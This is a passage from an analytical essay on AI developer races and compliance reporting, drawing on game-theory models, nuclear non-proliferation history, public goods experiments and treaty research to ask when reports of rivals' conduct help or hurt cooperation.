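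Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, perhaps through an evaluator embedded in the company. Firms in their model see each other's capabilities directly, but an evaluator could confirm that a developer was below an agreed limit without publishing how far below. Withholding that detail would matter if learning about a rival's capabilities made developers race harder, as it does in some other models.

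Their assumption that hidden systems have no effects probably understates the problem. A company can use an internal model to speed up its research, so a year of secret racing may produce a lead worth much more than half a year. But internal systems can also cause harm before release. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) points out that major unannounced deployments could account for a disproportionate share of a developer's risk. A developer that expected to suffer from that risk would have less reason to race in secret. However, faster research may let its lead keep growing, so it still seems likely to race in secret unless the internal danger is very high.

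### Unequal rivals and uncertain danger

Both models have two identical firms, and the tolerable lag stays the same for as long as they cooperate. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, instead models a leading and a following country that agree to pause, and finds that the time available to respond to cheating shrinks. At the start, the follower is six months behind but would need 12 months to catch a leader that had halted, because most of its progress comes from copying the leader and it has less to copy as it gets closer.

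But both countries' computing power keeps growing during the pause. A follower that starts cheating one year into the pause catches up in 8.6 months, and one that starts after two years catches up in 5.7 months. So a monitoring system that takes ten months to detect cheating is fast enough when the agreement begins but too slow a year later. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months to catch up, even if it cheated from the start.

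Detection need not be certain to deter cheating. In Gan's example, a country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both sides comply, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, and 1 if the other side finds out in time and resumes the race. A 32 per cent chance of timely detection is enough to remove the gain from cheating. But monitoring costs money, and responding faster requires more monitoring. Under Gan's assumptions about cost, the agreement stops being worthwhile after about 19 months.

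Those dates are also illustrative, and they depend on the assumption that a follower that overtakes the leader during the pause gains a decisive advantage. In the main example, though, a leader that restarted after the full 36-month pause would still be first to build an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. It is easier to accept the more general point that a reporting schedule that is adequate when developers sign an agreement may need to become faster as their computing power grows.

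Cooperation may be harder with more than two firms, though Fudenberg and Koh have not fully worked out how. They conjecture that if every racing firm adds to the danger, one firm's decision to stop makes the race safer for the others and may encourage them to continue. This would be a problem for an agreement that left out a major developer, even if its members reported to one another immediately.

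Both models also assume that the hazard is known, but *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) notes that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard. Developers may therefore disagree about which case of Proposition 4 they are in. If, in the worked example, A puts the hazard at 0.08 a year and B puts it at 0.20, B would be willing to pace with a lag of up to 4.6 years, but A would race even if it could see everything B did.

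How much firms gain by stopping also depends on the kind of danger. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* separates the danger of training a stronger system from the danger of using an existing one. *Racing to Ruin* includes only the danger of training, so stopping removes all the risk. If the risk remained at its current level after the firms stopped, they would gain less by stopping. Fudenberg and Koh show that whether they stop would then depend on how fast the risk is growing relative to its level and the discount rate. Under this assumption, the firms in the example of the race that ended after four years would never stop, even with immediate news.

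Restraint also depends on how much of a disaster's damage the firms themselves bear. If each disaster halved their future profits instead of ending them, a hazard of 0.20 would affect their decisions as a hazard of 0.10 does in the model, and the longest tolerable lag would fall from 4.6 years to zero. A developer that expected governments or the public to bear most of the damage would therefore need much faster news of its rivals' conduct to pace, and might not pace at all.

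Both models assume that reports may be late but are always accurate. Under that assumption, the threat to race forever after any sign of cheating does no harm while both firms comply, because neither has to carry it out. Real reports can be wrong, so the same threat could end an agreement that nobody had broken. If two developers each reported every quarter and 2 per cent of reports wrongly showed a violation, the chance of at least one false alarm within five years would be 55 per cent. With monthly reports and the same error rate, it would be 91 per cent. More frequent reports shorten the lag, but unless they are also more accurate, developers that respond to a single reported violation by racing forever will probably end up racing even if neither cheats.

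## How reports of violations can reduce compliance

Even accurate reports can lower compliance when developers already trust each other enough to comply. Suppose A thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that B complies. That is above A's critical belief of 2/3, so A complies without any report. Reporting then begins and, as in the earlier example, compliers publish a clean report 90 per cent of the time and violators 30 per cent. The table shows what A would see from 200 developers in B's position.

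| | Clean report | No clean report |
|---|---|---|
| **150 compliers** | 135 | 15 |
| **50 violators** | 15 | 35 |
| **A's belief that B complied** | 0.9 | 0.3 |

A's belief that B complied rises to 0.9 in three cases out of four and falls to 0.3 in the fourth, so its average stays at 0.75. No report can change the average, because if A expected a report to raise its belief on average, it should have raised its belief already. A was already certain to comply, so a clean report can't raise its chance of complying, but a missing one leads it to violate. That chance therefore falls from 100 per cent to 75 per cent. In 15 of the 50 cases where A violates, B had complied.

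When trust is low, the same reports increase compliance. With a starting belief of 0.5, A would never comply without reports but complies 60 per cent of the time with them.

A gains from the reports even when trust is high. Its expected payoff rises from 3 to about 3.3 because it avoids complying alongside some of the violators. When B complies, its expected payoff falls from 4 to 3.6 because it sometimes misses its publication date, and A then stops complying.

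The analysis so far takes B's conduct as given, but B may behave differently once it knows that A responds to reports. Suppose B acts first, and the 25 per cent who violate do so because violating alone is worth 5 to them, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Without reports, A complies whatever B does, so a B of this kind gets 5 by violating and 4 by complying. Once A responds to reports, violating gets B 5 only 30 per cent of the time and 2 otherwise, an average of 2.9. Complying gets B 4 in 90 per cent of cases and nothing in the rest, an average of 3.6, so B now does better by complying.

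Some developers will still violate the standard. If more than 14 in 15 complied, A would assume that a missing report was merely late and comply anyway, so developers would again gain by violating it. In equilibrium, about one developer in 15 violates the standard, and A disregards about two in five missing reports. Both developers comply 88 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent without reports. So when trust is already high, reports can increase compliance only by improving the conduct of the developer they describe.

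### A chain of withdrawals

With more than two developers, one reported violation can lead several others to withdraw. In the earlier group of six developers, with compliance thresholds from 0 to 5, all six comply at first. If a report reveals that the developer with a threshold of 2 is violating the standard, each of the other five sees only four others complying, so the developer that needs five withdraws. The remaining four then each see three others complying, so the developer that needs four withdraws. The developer that needs three now sees only two others and withdraws too, which leaves only the developers with thresholds of 0 and 1.

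If the most demanding developer had needed four others instead of five, nobody else would have withdrawn. The outcome also depends on which developer violates, because in this group the number still complying at the end always equals the violator's threshold. If the developer with a threshold of 5 violates, all the others keep complying. Compliance ends entirely if the violator is the developer that used to comply unconditionally.

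If the violation had stayed secret, the other five developers would have kept complying, so anyone who knew about it and wanted to preserve the agreement would have had a reason to keep quiet.

### Why the United States hid other countries' nuclear programmes

Carnegie and Carson (2018), in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, argue that the United States kept quiet about several countries that were secretly developing nuclear weapons. They describe two ways publicity can lead to further violations. One is pessimism. A government that learns that many others are breaking a rule may conclude that breaking it would damage its own reputation less than it had thought. The other is threat. A government that learns that a particular neighbour or enemy is arming may decide to arm in self-defence.

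In one model, an enforcer discovers a violation that a third state cannot see. If the enforcer publicises it, the violator can either return to compliance and escape punishment or continue and suffer sanctions. The third state then decides whether to violate too. The enforcer publicises the violation if the violator would back down, because the third state would then have nothing to fear, or if the third state would comply regardless. It hides the violation only if the violator would persist and the news would cause the third state to violate.

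Carnegie and Carson test this rule on 13 cases since the late 1960s, when governments negotiated the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They use declassified American documents and histories to judge whether officials expected the violator to back down and whether they expected other countries to copy the violation. Iraq counts as two cases because American leverage over it changed.

| | Violator likely to back down | Violator unlikely to back down |
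|---|---|---|
| **Low risk that others follow** | Publicised: Algeria, Libya | Publicised: Argentina, Brazil |
| **High risk that others follow** | Publicised: North Korea, South Korea, Taiwan, Iraq after 1990 | Hidden: India, Israel, Pakistan, South Africa, Iraq before 1990 |

Israel is the clearest case of concealment. By 1969 American officials had concluded that Israel had a nuclear weapon and would not give it up. They feared that Egypt and Syria would ask for Soviet nuclear protection or eventually build their own weapons, and that more distant countries would be less likely to sign the treaty. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". In September 1969 Nixon and the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, reached an understanding that Israel would neither test a weapon nor announce that it had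 one. The story leaked to the New York Times in 1970, but officials hoped that enough doubt would remain to hold other countries back.

South Korea's programme could also have provoked its neighbours, but the United States expected pressure to work because it was South Korea's military protector and largest trading partner. In 1975 and 1976 American officials warned potential nuclear suppliers and leaked the story to newspapers. They also threatened to cut South Korea's loans and military aid. South Korea suspended the programme in December 1976. The United States expected pressure on Brazil to fail but publicised the Brazilian programme anyway, because it didn't think Argentina, the neighbour most likely to react, would respond by building a bomb.

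Carnegie and Carson also argue that a wish to protect allies does not explain the pattern, because Iraq and India were not American allies. A wish to avoid looking powerless does not explain it either, since the United States publicised the programmes in Argentina and Brazil without expecting to stop them. They concede that other motives could also explain why the United States concealed Pakistan's programme.

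The documents are good evidence of what American officials believed and did, but much weaker evidence that the officials were right about the effects of publicity, because nobody can observe what Egypt would have done if the United States had confirmed that Israel had a bomb. Iraq, one of Israel's enemies, sought nuclear weapons during the years of concealment, so secrecy did not prevent every reaction. Carnegie and Carson also count private warnings to other governments as publicity, so the South Korean case is weaker evidence about public reports than it appears to be in the table.

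There is less evidence that reports reduce compliance through pessimism than through threat. The formal model assumes that a state's willingness to comply does not depend on how many others comply, so the third state in the model reacts only to the threat. Officials did worry about a general loss of faith in the treaty, and a 1975 CIA study argued for delaying each new country's nuclear debut to slow the momentum of change, but this evidence, too, shows only what officials feared.

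Both mechanisms could operate among AI developers. A developer might speed up because a particular rival had secretly broken the standard and was about to overtake it, or it might stop taking the standard seriously because several companies had ignored it. A developer in an assurance game that only wanted to keep its customers would be responding to the threat of being overtaken.

### What silence means when a monitor hides violations

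Hiding violations supports compliance only while others take the absence of reports to mean that there are no violations. Carnegie and Carson point out that if an enforcer sometimes hides violations, states may suspect hidden violations even when there are none, and may violate in response. The enforcer would like to promise to reveal every violation it finds, but it would be tempted to break the promise whenever it found one that it couldn't reverse.

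Hiding violations to encourage compliance can reduce it instead if the monitor hides too many. Suppose A initially believes there is a 0.6 probability that B complies, A complies only if that probability is above 2/3, and the monitor sees everything B does. If the monitor publishes every violation, A can infer from its silence that B complied, so A complies 60 per cent of the time. If the monitor hides every violation, A learns nothing from silence and never complies. If it hides slightly under three quarters of violations, silence raises A's belief to just over 2/3, and A complies almost 90 per cent of the time.

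A monitor that wanted only to maximise A's compliance would choose the last policy, although A would be complying alongside a violator in about a third of those cases. The policy works only if the monitor keeps publishing the other violations, but each time it found one, it would gain by hiding it too. Once A realised this, it would stop complying.

A body with less freedom to choose what it publishes would be easier to believe. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered how advanced Iraq's hidden programme was, and governments gave the International Atomic Energy Agency stronger powers to inspect. Carnegie and Carson think governments may have done so partly because they feared further concealment by the United States. A standards body run by AI developers would be similarly tempted to hide violations that might cause its members to leave. It could reduce that temptation by adopting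 fixed publication rules in advance.

### Enforcement that makes cheating look common

Publicity about punishment can also make people think that violations are widespread. *The Logic of Reciprocity* (Kahan, 2003) argues that most people contribute to a common good if they believe others are contributing, and hold back if they feel exploited. Some stop as soon as they see anyone cheat, while others tolerate a fair amount of cheating. A few committed cheats can therefore cause the least tolerant contributors to stop, which causes the next least tolerant to stop, as in the chain of six developers.

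On this view, a government that heavily publicises a crackdown on tax evasion may lead honest taxpayers to conclude that evasion is more common than they had thought. Kahan cites research in which highly politicised audit campaigns tended to increase cheating. He also cites an experiment in which Minnesota wrote to some taxpayers that compliance was higher than most people believed. According to Kahan, these taxpayers reported more income and claimed fewer deductions than a control group, and they paid more than taxpayers whom the state had warned about closer auditing.

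The Minnesota evidence is doubtful. Marsha Blumenthal, Charles Christian and Joel Slemrod analysed the experiment in 2001 and found little or no evidence that such appeals affected compliance overall. Kahan's broader finding that people who think evasion is common are more likely to evade is also hard to interpret, because people who cheat may tell themselves that everyone does it.

Kahan makes an exception for people who already expect most others to cheat. A credible penalty can make them more willing to contribute, because they now expect others to behave better. This fits the arithmetic for A and B, in which reports reduced compliance when trust was high and increased it when trust was low. Carnegie and Carson similarly expect publicity to have little effect on states that already assume violations are common.

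Kahan proposes giving the overall rate of compliance at least as much prominence as the violations. A regulator could announce that five of six developers had complied, rather than only that one had not. This would probably help less with AI developers than with taxpayers. A taxpayer can only guess what millions of strangers do, so a headline may change the guess a great deal. A developer with five known rivals can work out that a single violator is a fifth of them.

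### When capability reports increase risk

Capability reports can make a race more dangerous even if nobody has violated anything. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a race that the team with the best performance always wins. If the teams in the model are hostile enough to one another, the race is more dangerous when they know each other's capabilities. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) extends the model to races that the weaker side can win by luck.

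The model has two states, each with a given capability. Each chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the probability that it will avoid a disaster if it wins. Safety slows a state down, so its performance in the race is its capability minus its safety. A state gets 1 if it wins without a disaster, and both get 0 if there is a disaster. If its rival wins safely, a state gets something in between, and it gets less the more hostile the two are. Decisiveness measures how much a small lead in performance improves a state's chance of winning.

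Suppose a safe victory by the rival is worth only 0.1 and the better performer always wins. If both capabilities are public, safety depends on the gap between them. If each state knows only its own capability, safety depends on how strong the state is. The model's equations give these risks of disaster for two pairs of states:

| Leader's capability | Rival's capability | Risk if capabilities are public | Risk if they are private |
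|---|---|---|---|
| **2.00** | 1.91 | 90% | 0% |
| **0.95** | 0.05 | 0% | 50% |

In the first pair, two strong states that don't know each other's capabilities both feel able to maintain full safety. Once they learn that they are almost level, both reduce safety to get ahead. In the second pair, a weak leader takes risks because it fears it is behind, and would slow down if it knew how far ahead it was. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 3, the average risk is about 27 per cent with public information and 13 per cent with private information.

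When luck matters more, cutting corners gives a state less chance of overtaking a close rival, so close rivals have less reason to do it. As the role of luck grows, risk falls faster with public information than with private information, until public information becomes safer. For AI companies, this suggests that capability reports would be most dangerous in a market where a slightly better model takes most of the customers.

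Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with historical examples. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rapidly built its own. By 1961, when the United States learned the truth, it had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate information might have prevented some of that build-up. But when the Soviet Union publicly launched the first satellite in October 1957, the United States hurried to catch up and launched its own within four months. These cases show that the mechanisms are plausible, but they do not test the model, because the two races differed in many other ways.

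A wide gap between rivals can be more dangerous than a close race. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford and colleagues, 2021) implies that a wider gap lowers risk between mildly hostile states but raises it between very hostile ones. A developer that is far behind and strongly fears its rival's victory may take risks that it would avoid if the two were level.

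A report of a violation often also reveals something about the violator's capabilities. If a report shows that a developer exceeded a limit on model size, its rivals learn that the developer is unreliable and that it may be ahead. They may stop complying because they no longer trust it, or because they think they have to catch up. A report that named the broken rule but not the resulting model's abilities would give them less reason to race.

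### Responding without withdrawing

Developers can avoid some of this damage by tolerating a single violation. In the chain of six, the most demanding developer only had to accept one absence. Tolerance also reduces the harm from false alarms. In the earlier example of quarterly reports with a 2 per cent error rate, the chance of a mistaken response within five years falls from 55 per cent to about 1.5 per cent if each developer responds only when the other appears to violate twice in a row.

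The drawback is that waiting for a second quarterly report would extend the time a real violation could go unanswered from five months to eight. In the earlier example with a hazard of 0.12 a year, that would leave almost no margin before pacing broke down. A developer could also exploit the rule by violating the standard every other quarter.

Reporting a violation together with its remedy can also limit withdrawals. When the violator in Carnegie and Carson's model returns to compliance, the third state no longer has a reason to violate. The withdrawals in the chain of six can also reverse. If the developer that needs two others complies again, it brings the number complying to three, which is enough for the developer that needs three others to return. Those that need four and five then follow. But rivals would need proof of the remedy as convincing as the evidence of the violation before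 they returned.

An auditor could give a developer time to fix a violation before publishing a report on it. But if the auditor published only fixed violations, rivals would never learn about the unfixed ones, which should concern them most, and they would come to doubt that no report meant no violation. The auditor could avoid this by setting a fixed deadline and then publishing the violation whether or not the developer had fixed it, though this would delay reports.

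Penalizing the violator directly can make withdrawal unnecessary. Suppose a regulator fines any developer that fails to publish a clean report, and the fine lowers that developer's payoff by 2. If A keeps complying, a developer for which violating alone is worth 5 now expects 3.6 from violating and 3.8 from complying. It therefore complies, and A has no reason to stop. A fine below about 1.7 would not deter this developer, because one complier in ten would also have to pay it.

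Kahan favours such penalties because people already know that a few committed cheats exist, so punishing them does not suggest that everyone else is cheating. The punishment also reassures the least tolerant contributors, who might otherwise leave first. His model case is the prosecution of the hotel owner Leona Helmsley, notorious for saying that "only the little people pay" taxes.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds targeted penalties to the earlier model of a race for a prize. Before the race, two developers can pledge to act safely, and the pledge takes effect only if both make it. If one breaks the pledge, the other developer or an outside institution slows the violator down. A developer that refuses to pledge faces no penalty.

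The penalty works best when it slows the punisher only a little. In one version, punishment cuts the violator's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's from 1 to 0.7, so the punisher stays ahead. If the punisher loses as much speed as the violator, it stops while the violator still moves at 0.5. Some developers in the model then make false pledges and go unpunished. An institution outside the race has no speed to lose when it imposes the penalty.

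Pledges also work better than punishing every unsafe developer. At intermediate levels of risk, where developers race even though it is against their common interest, unsafe conduct is usually less common when they can make pledges. Developers who pledge and punish also act unsafely when a rival refuses to pledge, so refusing brings no advantage. At low risk, most developers race without pledging, which Han and colleagues count as a good result because it benefits the developers. Like the original model, this assessment leaves out harm to the public.

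These penalties can deter developers from breaking a pledge, but they don't apply to developers that never make one. In the model, developers race when another refuses to pledge, so a standard that left out a major company or country could still fail even if its members reliably punished violations. The model also has only two developers at a time, and each always knows when the other has broken a pledge. If reports were as unreliable as those in the examples above, developers would sometimes punish others that had complied.

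In their work on incentives, Han and colleagues suggest that developers could slow a violator by reporting it to the authorities and the media, or by refusing to collaborate with it. But if competing developers agreed not to deal with the violator, they could face an antitrust claim for a group boycott. Developers would run less legal risk if each reported what it knew and left the penalty to a regulator.

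## Experiments on people who see what others do

The models described so far include an assumption about how a developer responds when it learns what its rivals have done. Economists have measured how people respond to such news, mostly with the public goods game. In a common version, four people receive 20 tokens each and decide how many to put into a shared project. Each token in the project returns 0.4 tokens to every member of the group, whoever contributed it. Each person ends up with 32 tokens if all four contribute everything, and with 20 if nobody contributes. If three contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing, the fourth ends up with 44 and the others with 24.

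In money terms this is a prisoner's dilemma, because a token returns only 0.4 to the person who contributes it, whatever the others do. People who cared only about money would contribute nothing. But people who also care about fairness may want to contribute as long as the others do, which makes the game closer to an assurance game for them.

### How many people cooperate conditionally

Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, asked 44 students at the University of Zurich for two decisions. The first was a single contribution, made without knowing what the others would do. For the second, students filled in a table showing what they would contribute for each whole-number average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20 tokens. A die then picked one member of each group, whose contribution came from the table, while the other three contributed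 the amounts in their first decisions. If those three had contributed 4, 6 and 8, the fourth contributed whatever she had entered in the row for an average of 6.

This technique, called the strategy method, shows what a person would do at every level of cooperation, including levels that never occur. People have a reason to fill in the table honestly because any row might determine their pay. The students played only once, so those who entered rising contributions could not have been trying to build a reputation.

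Half of the students (22) entered higher contributions when the others gave more. Another 13 entered zero whatever the others gave. Six roughly matched the others up to about 10 tokens and then gave less as the others gave more, and three fitted none of these patterns. The six behaved like the developers in LaCroix and Mohseni's model that stop cooperating once enough others do, although in this game an extra token is always worth the same to the group.

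Only four of the 22 conditional cooperators matched the others' average exactly in every row, and 88 per cent of the group's entries were at or below that average.

*Conditional cooperation* (Thöni and Volk, 2018) checked these results against 17 replications with more than 7,000 individual observations. The replications had used differing criteria to sort people, so Thöni and Volk applied one refined definition to all of them. Conditional cooperation was still the most common pattern, and free riding was still frequent. The exact shares vary. In *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009), another 140 students in Zurich were given the table, and 55 per cent were conditional cooperators and 23 per cent free riders.

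Some of these people may have misunderstood the game. In 2016 Maxwell Burton-Chellew, Claire El Mouden and Stuart West reported an experiment in which people filled in the same kind of table while playing with computers, which gain nothing from a contribution. Many still gave more when the computers gave more. But when experimenters vary the return on a token, conditional cooperators tend to match others only if doing so makes the group better off, which suggests that many of them do understand the game. The possible confusion matters for AI developers because a large company has staff to work out what is in its interest and is less likely to cooperate by mistake.

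### Why cooperation declines even with accurate information

Fischbacher and Gächter's 140 students also played ten ordinary rounds in groups of four, redrawn at random each time. In each round they guessed what the others would contribute, earning a little extra for accuracy, and afterward they learned their group's true total. Contributions started at about 8 tokens and fell by roughly 0.6 tokens a round, with a decline in all six sessions.

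The tables help explain why. Averaged over all the students, they imply that a person contributes about 0.96 tokens plus 0.425 tokens for each token that the others give on average. Suppose everyone follows this rule and expects the others to give what they gave last time. If the average contribution is 8 tokens in the first round, it will fall to 4.4 in the second, 2.8 in the third and 2.1 in the fourth, and settle near 1.7. Contributions fall even though the group has no free riders, because everyone is willing to cooperate if the others do but gives less than they expect the others to give.

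In simulations where people matched the others' contributions exactly, contributions stayed at about 8 tokens. Fischbacher and Gächter conclude that imperfect matching causes the decline and that free riders only speed it up. They also tested whether people simply become more pessimistic as a game goes on, and found that beliefs about others' contributions fell only because contributions did.

The decline was slower than the rule above implies. The students contributed more than their tables predicted, especially in the early rounds. They also revised their beliefs gradually, giving a weight of about 0.57 to what they had believed before and 0.42 to what they had just seen. In the simulations, people who based their beliefs only on the latest figure stopped cooperating much sooner. A trusted report could therefore speed up a decline among developers that each do slightly less than their rivals.

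If the standard vaguely requires "appropriate" testing, each developer could test slightly less than its rivals, and testing would shrink from one model to the next while every report still showed compliance. If the standard set a fixed minimum, a developer could only comply or violate, and compliance would depend on thresholds like those of the six developers in the earlier example.

### Showing contributions, earnings or names

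In the group with three full contributors and one free rider, an experimenter could show everyone the contributions (20, 20, 20 and 0) or the earnings (24, 24, 24 and 44). Anyone who knows the rules can work out either list from the other. Yet *Feedback, punishment and cooperation in public good experiments* (Nikiforakis, 2010) found that people who saw earnings cooperated significantly less than people who saw contributions.

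*Contribution and Payoff Feedback in Public Good Experiments with Punishment*, an earlier conference paper by Nikiforakis, reports an experiment of this kind with 48 students at Royal Holloway, University of London. The students stayed in the same groups of four for ten rounds. After each round, six groups saw each member's contribution and the other six saw each member's earnings. Members could then punish one another, paying 1 token to take 2 from someone else. The computer renumbered the members every round so that nobody could build a reputation.

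Groups that saw contributions gave about half of their tokens throughout. In groups that saw earnings, contributions fell steadily from the third round, about as fast as in a similar game without punishment. Of two groups that started at similar levels, the one that saw contributions was giving all 20 tokens by the third round and still gave all 20 in the tenth, while the one that saw earnings averaged 12.25 tokens in the third round and 0.5 in the tenth. Other groups differed less, and with only six groups on each side, the overall difference in the later rounds was significant only at the 10 per cent level.

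Punishment was somewhat less frequent among people who saw earnings, which may explain part of the decline. Their punishments also appeared mistaken less often, with 21.5 per cent hitting someone who had contributed at least as much as the punisher, compared with 33.6 per cent among people who saw contributions. Accurate information about contributions therefore did not ensure that people punished the right targets, which is a reason to be cautious about leaving penalties to rival developers.

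Seeing earnings may encourage people to compare themselves with others and compete. It also makes them more likely to imitate the highest earner, who is the free rider, instead of the highest contributor. Bigoni and Suetens (2012), in *Feedback and dynamics in public good experiments*, found lower contributions when people saw earnings than when they saw contributions. People with a strong tendency to contribute were more likely than others to copy the highest contributor, and to look at individual contributions when they could choose what to see. If developers are similar, those already inclined to comply may pay the most attention to compliance reports.

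AI developers see one another's funding rounds, revenue figures and test scores in the press whether or not anyone publishes a compliance report, so the practical choice is whether to add information about compliance. Adding it may help. In *Ignorance is not always Bliss*, an earlier version of Bigoni and Suetens' paper, contributions declined more slowly when people saw individual contributions and earnings as well as the group total than when they saw only the total. Information about earnings may therefore do the most harm when it replaces information about contributions.

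However, showing people what each member of a group contributed does not always raise contributions. The economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz argued in 1972 that people shirk less when others can see how much each of them does. Croson tested this in *Feedback in Voluntary Contribution Mechanisms* by telling some participants what each member of their team had contributed and others only the team's total. Average contributions were the same in both groups.

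Identifying contributors seems to matter more than showing how much each one gave. In *Public goods experiments without confidentiality* (2004), James Andreoni and Ragan Petrie reported that people contributed more when others could see their photograph beside the amount they had given. Showing individual amounts without identifying anyone did not have this effect. Pride and shame may explain the result better than conditional cooperation does, since people who knew they would be identified had a reason to give more even if they expected nobody to follow their example.

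A compliance report that names developers is closer to the version of the experiment with photographs, while an industry-wide figure is closer to a team total. The overall compliance rate that Kahan would publicise does not by itself put pressure on any particular company. Publishing each company's result as well would add that pressure, but companies named for violations might then withdraw.

### A laboratory race between two companies

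In Fernández Domingos and Han's online experiment, each participant played a company racing one rival to develop a technology. In every round, both chose safe or unsafe development at the same time. Safe development moved a company forward one step, and unsafe development moved it one and a half. Unsafe development also earned more points each round, with 2.4 if the rival was safe and 2 if the rival was unsafe, compared with 1 and 0.6 for safe development. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one. The company in front at the end won 100 points, or the two shared them if they were level.

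A winner could then lose everything it had earned. The chance was the share of rounds in which it had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. With a 90 per cent maximum, a winner that had been unsafe in five of nine rounds had a 50 per cent chance of losing everything. A company that lost the race kept its smaller earnings. Unsafe development could therefore wipe out the earnings of the company that chose it but never those of its rival, so the experiment leaves out the shared danger that might put real developers in an assurance game.

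Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance a prediction that the 60 and 90 per cent groups would differ, but they found no clear difference. They had also expected people's general attitude to risk, measured with a choice between gambles, to predict how often they acted unsafely, but the data did not support that either.

Among the other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, the strongest was a response to the rival's choice. The odds that a participant would choose unsafe development were about 1.8 times as high after a rival's unsafe choice as after a safe one (a coefficient of 0.607). A participant otherwise equally likely to choose either would then have a 65 per cent chance of choosing unsafe development. These figures apply to participants who had been safe in the previous round and were in an average position in the race.

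The model Fernández Domingos and Han planned in advance gives a weaker result. Its coefficient is 0.282, which corresponds to odds about 1.3 times as high, and falls just short of the usual standard of significance (p = 0.057). This model allows for some pairs being generally less safe than others, so part of the larger figure may reflect differences between pairs rather than participants' responses to their rival's latest move.

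The evidence about falling behind is also mixed, although falling behind comes first in the paper's title. When both companies had just made safe choices, each additional step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of an unsafe choice, so participants who were behind were more likely to take the risk. But this result is barely statistically significant, and it is no longer significant if the analysis leaves out first-round behaviour. After a participant's own unsafe choice, being ahead was associated with slightly more unsafe behaviour.

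The experiment supports the idea that people act less safely when their rivals do, but it can't show whether reporting makes a race safer, because every participant could always see the rival's last choice, progress, earnings and accumulated risk. To test reporting, an experimenter would have to show the rival's choices to some pairs immediately, to others after a delay and to others never. It would also help to show some participants only the rival's safety choices, which would resemble a compliance report, and others only its progress, which would resemble a capability report.

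*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) repeated the race with AI language models as the players and added versions with three to five companies. The seven models differed widely in how they responded to rivals, even when they acted unsafely about equally often. It is doubtful whether these differences reflect strategy, because models that could recite the rules were often poor at keeping track of the race or calculating their expected payoff. Some also changed their choices when the experimenters gave them correct arithmetic or relabelled the options, although the game was the same. The results are therefore weak evidence of how people or companies would behave.

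### From students to companies

Most of these experiments involved students playing for small sums. Participants earned about $21 on average in the first Zurich experiment and £9.60 at Royal Holloway. Someone who gives up a few dollars to be fair might still refuse to give up a billion dollars of other people's money. The finding that about half of the students were conditional cooperators therefore doesn't show that about half of AI developers are.

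Companies make decisions in groups. In 2003 Tim Wildschut and colleagues combined the results of many experiments and found that groups dealing with other groups were generally more competitive than individuals dealing with individuals. But Francesco Feri, Bernd Irlenbusch and Matthias Sutter reported in 2010 that small teams did better than individuals in coordination games, where everyone gains by settling on the same choice. Experiments on individuals may therefore overestimate how much companies would cooperate if developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, and underestimate it if they are in an assurance game. Neither set of experiments used real boards, whose members have legal duties and may own shares in the company.

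In some ways companies have stronger reasons to reciprocate than the students had. To measure preferences alone, the Zurich experimenters prevented participants from building reputations. Leading AI developers know who their rivals are and expect to compete with them for years, so a company could match its rivals' restraint purely because it expects to profit. The share of people who reciprocate without that incentive is therefore weak evidence of how many companies would reciprocate with it.

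The gradual decline seems more likely to carry over to AI developers, because it requires only that each participant does slightly less than the others. A manager with a budget to meet has reason to seek the cheapest form of compliance that rivals will accept, and investors who compare quarterly results may reward the company that finds it. A board could resist this by deciding in advance the minimum it will do and how many rivals must do the same. It would then be less likely to drift than the students, who chose again every round.

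However, the company's lawyers might advise against publishing a promise to match competitors, because plaintiffs in a case like Buist v. Anthropic could use it as evidence. A board could keep the promise private, but rivals that did not know about it would have less reason to expect the company to match their compliance.

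## Reporting in arms control, currency, pollution and torture treaties

Treaties provide evidence about large organisations with lawyers, secrets and a lot to lose, which experiments with students can't. Some treaty parties have reported to one another for decades. Parties also keep most of their promises, which Chayes and Chayes took as a sign that treaties can work without much punishment. Because they thought most violations were not deliberate, they wanted treaty bodies to clarify the rules, help parties that were struggling to comply and ask other violators to explain themselves.

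In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom (1996) agreed that governments generally comply with treaties, but disputed that this makes enforcement unimportant. They argued that governments often write treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. They called a treaty deep if it makes governments depart far from what they would otherwise have done. Each party has more to gain by cheating on a deeper treaty, so deeper treaties need stronger penalties.

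High compliance can mislead observers about how much a standard achieves, as an example with two developers shows. Suppose that following a standard of depth *d* lowers a developer's payoff by *d*² and raises the other's by 4*d*. If both comply, each gets 4*d* − *d*², which is highest at a depth of 2, where each gets 4. But cheating at that depth would raise a developer's payoff by 4, so only a penalty of at least 4 would deter it. If the largest available penalty is 1, the deepest standard both will keep has a depth of 1 and gives each of them 3. An observer would see perfect compliance with mild penalties, even though the developers had accepted only half the restraint that would benefit them most.

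A related problem is the selection effect, the error of crediting an agreement with good behaviour by parties that joined because they would have behaved well anyway. Suppose six of ten developers already test every model for a month and four do not. If a new standard requires a month of testing and those six sign it, only the signatories will comply, and all of their compliance reports will be true, but the standard won't have added any testing.

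### Missiles and biological weapons

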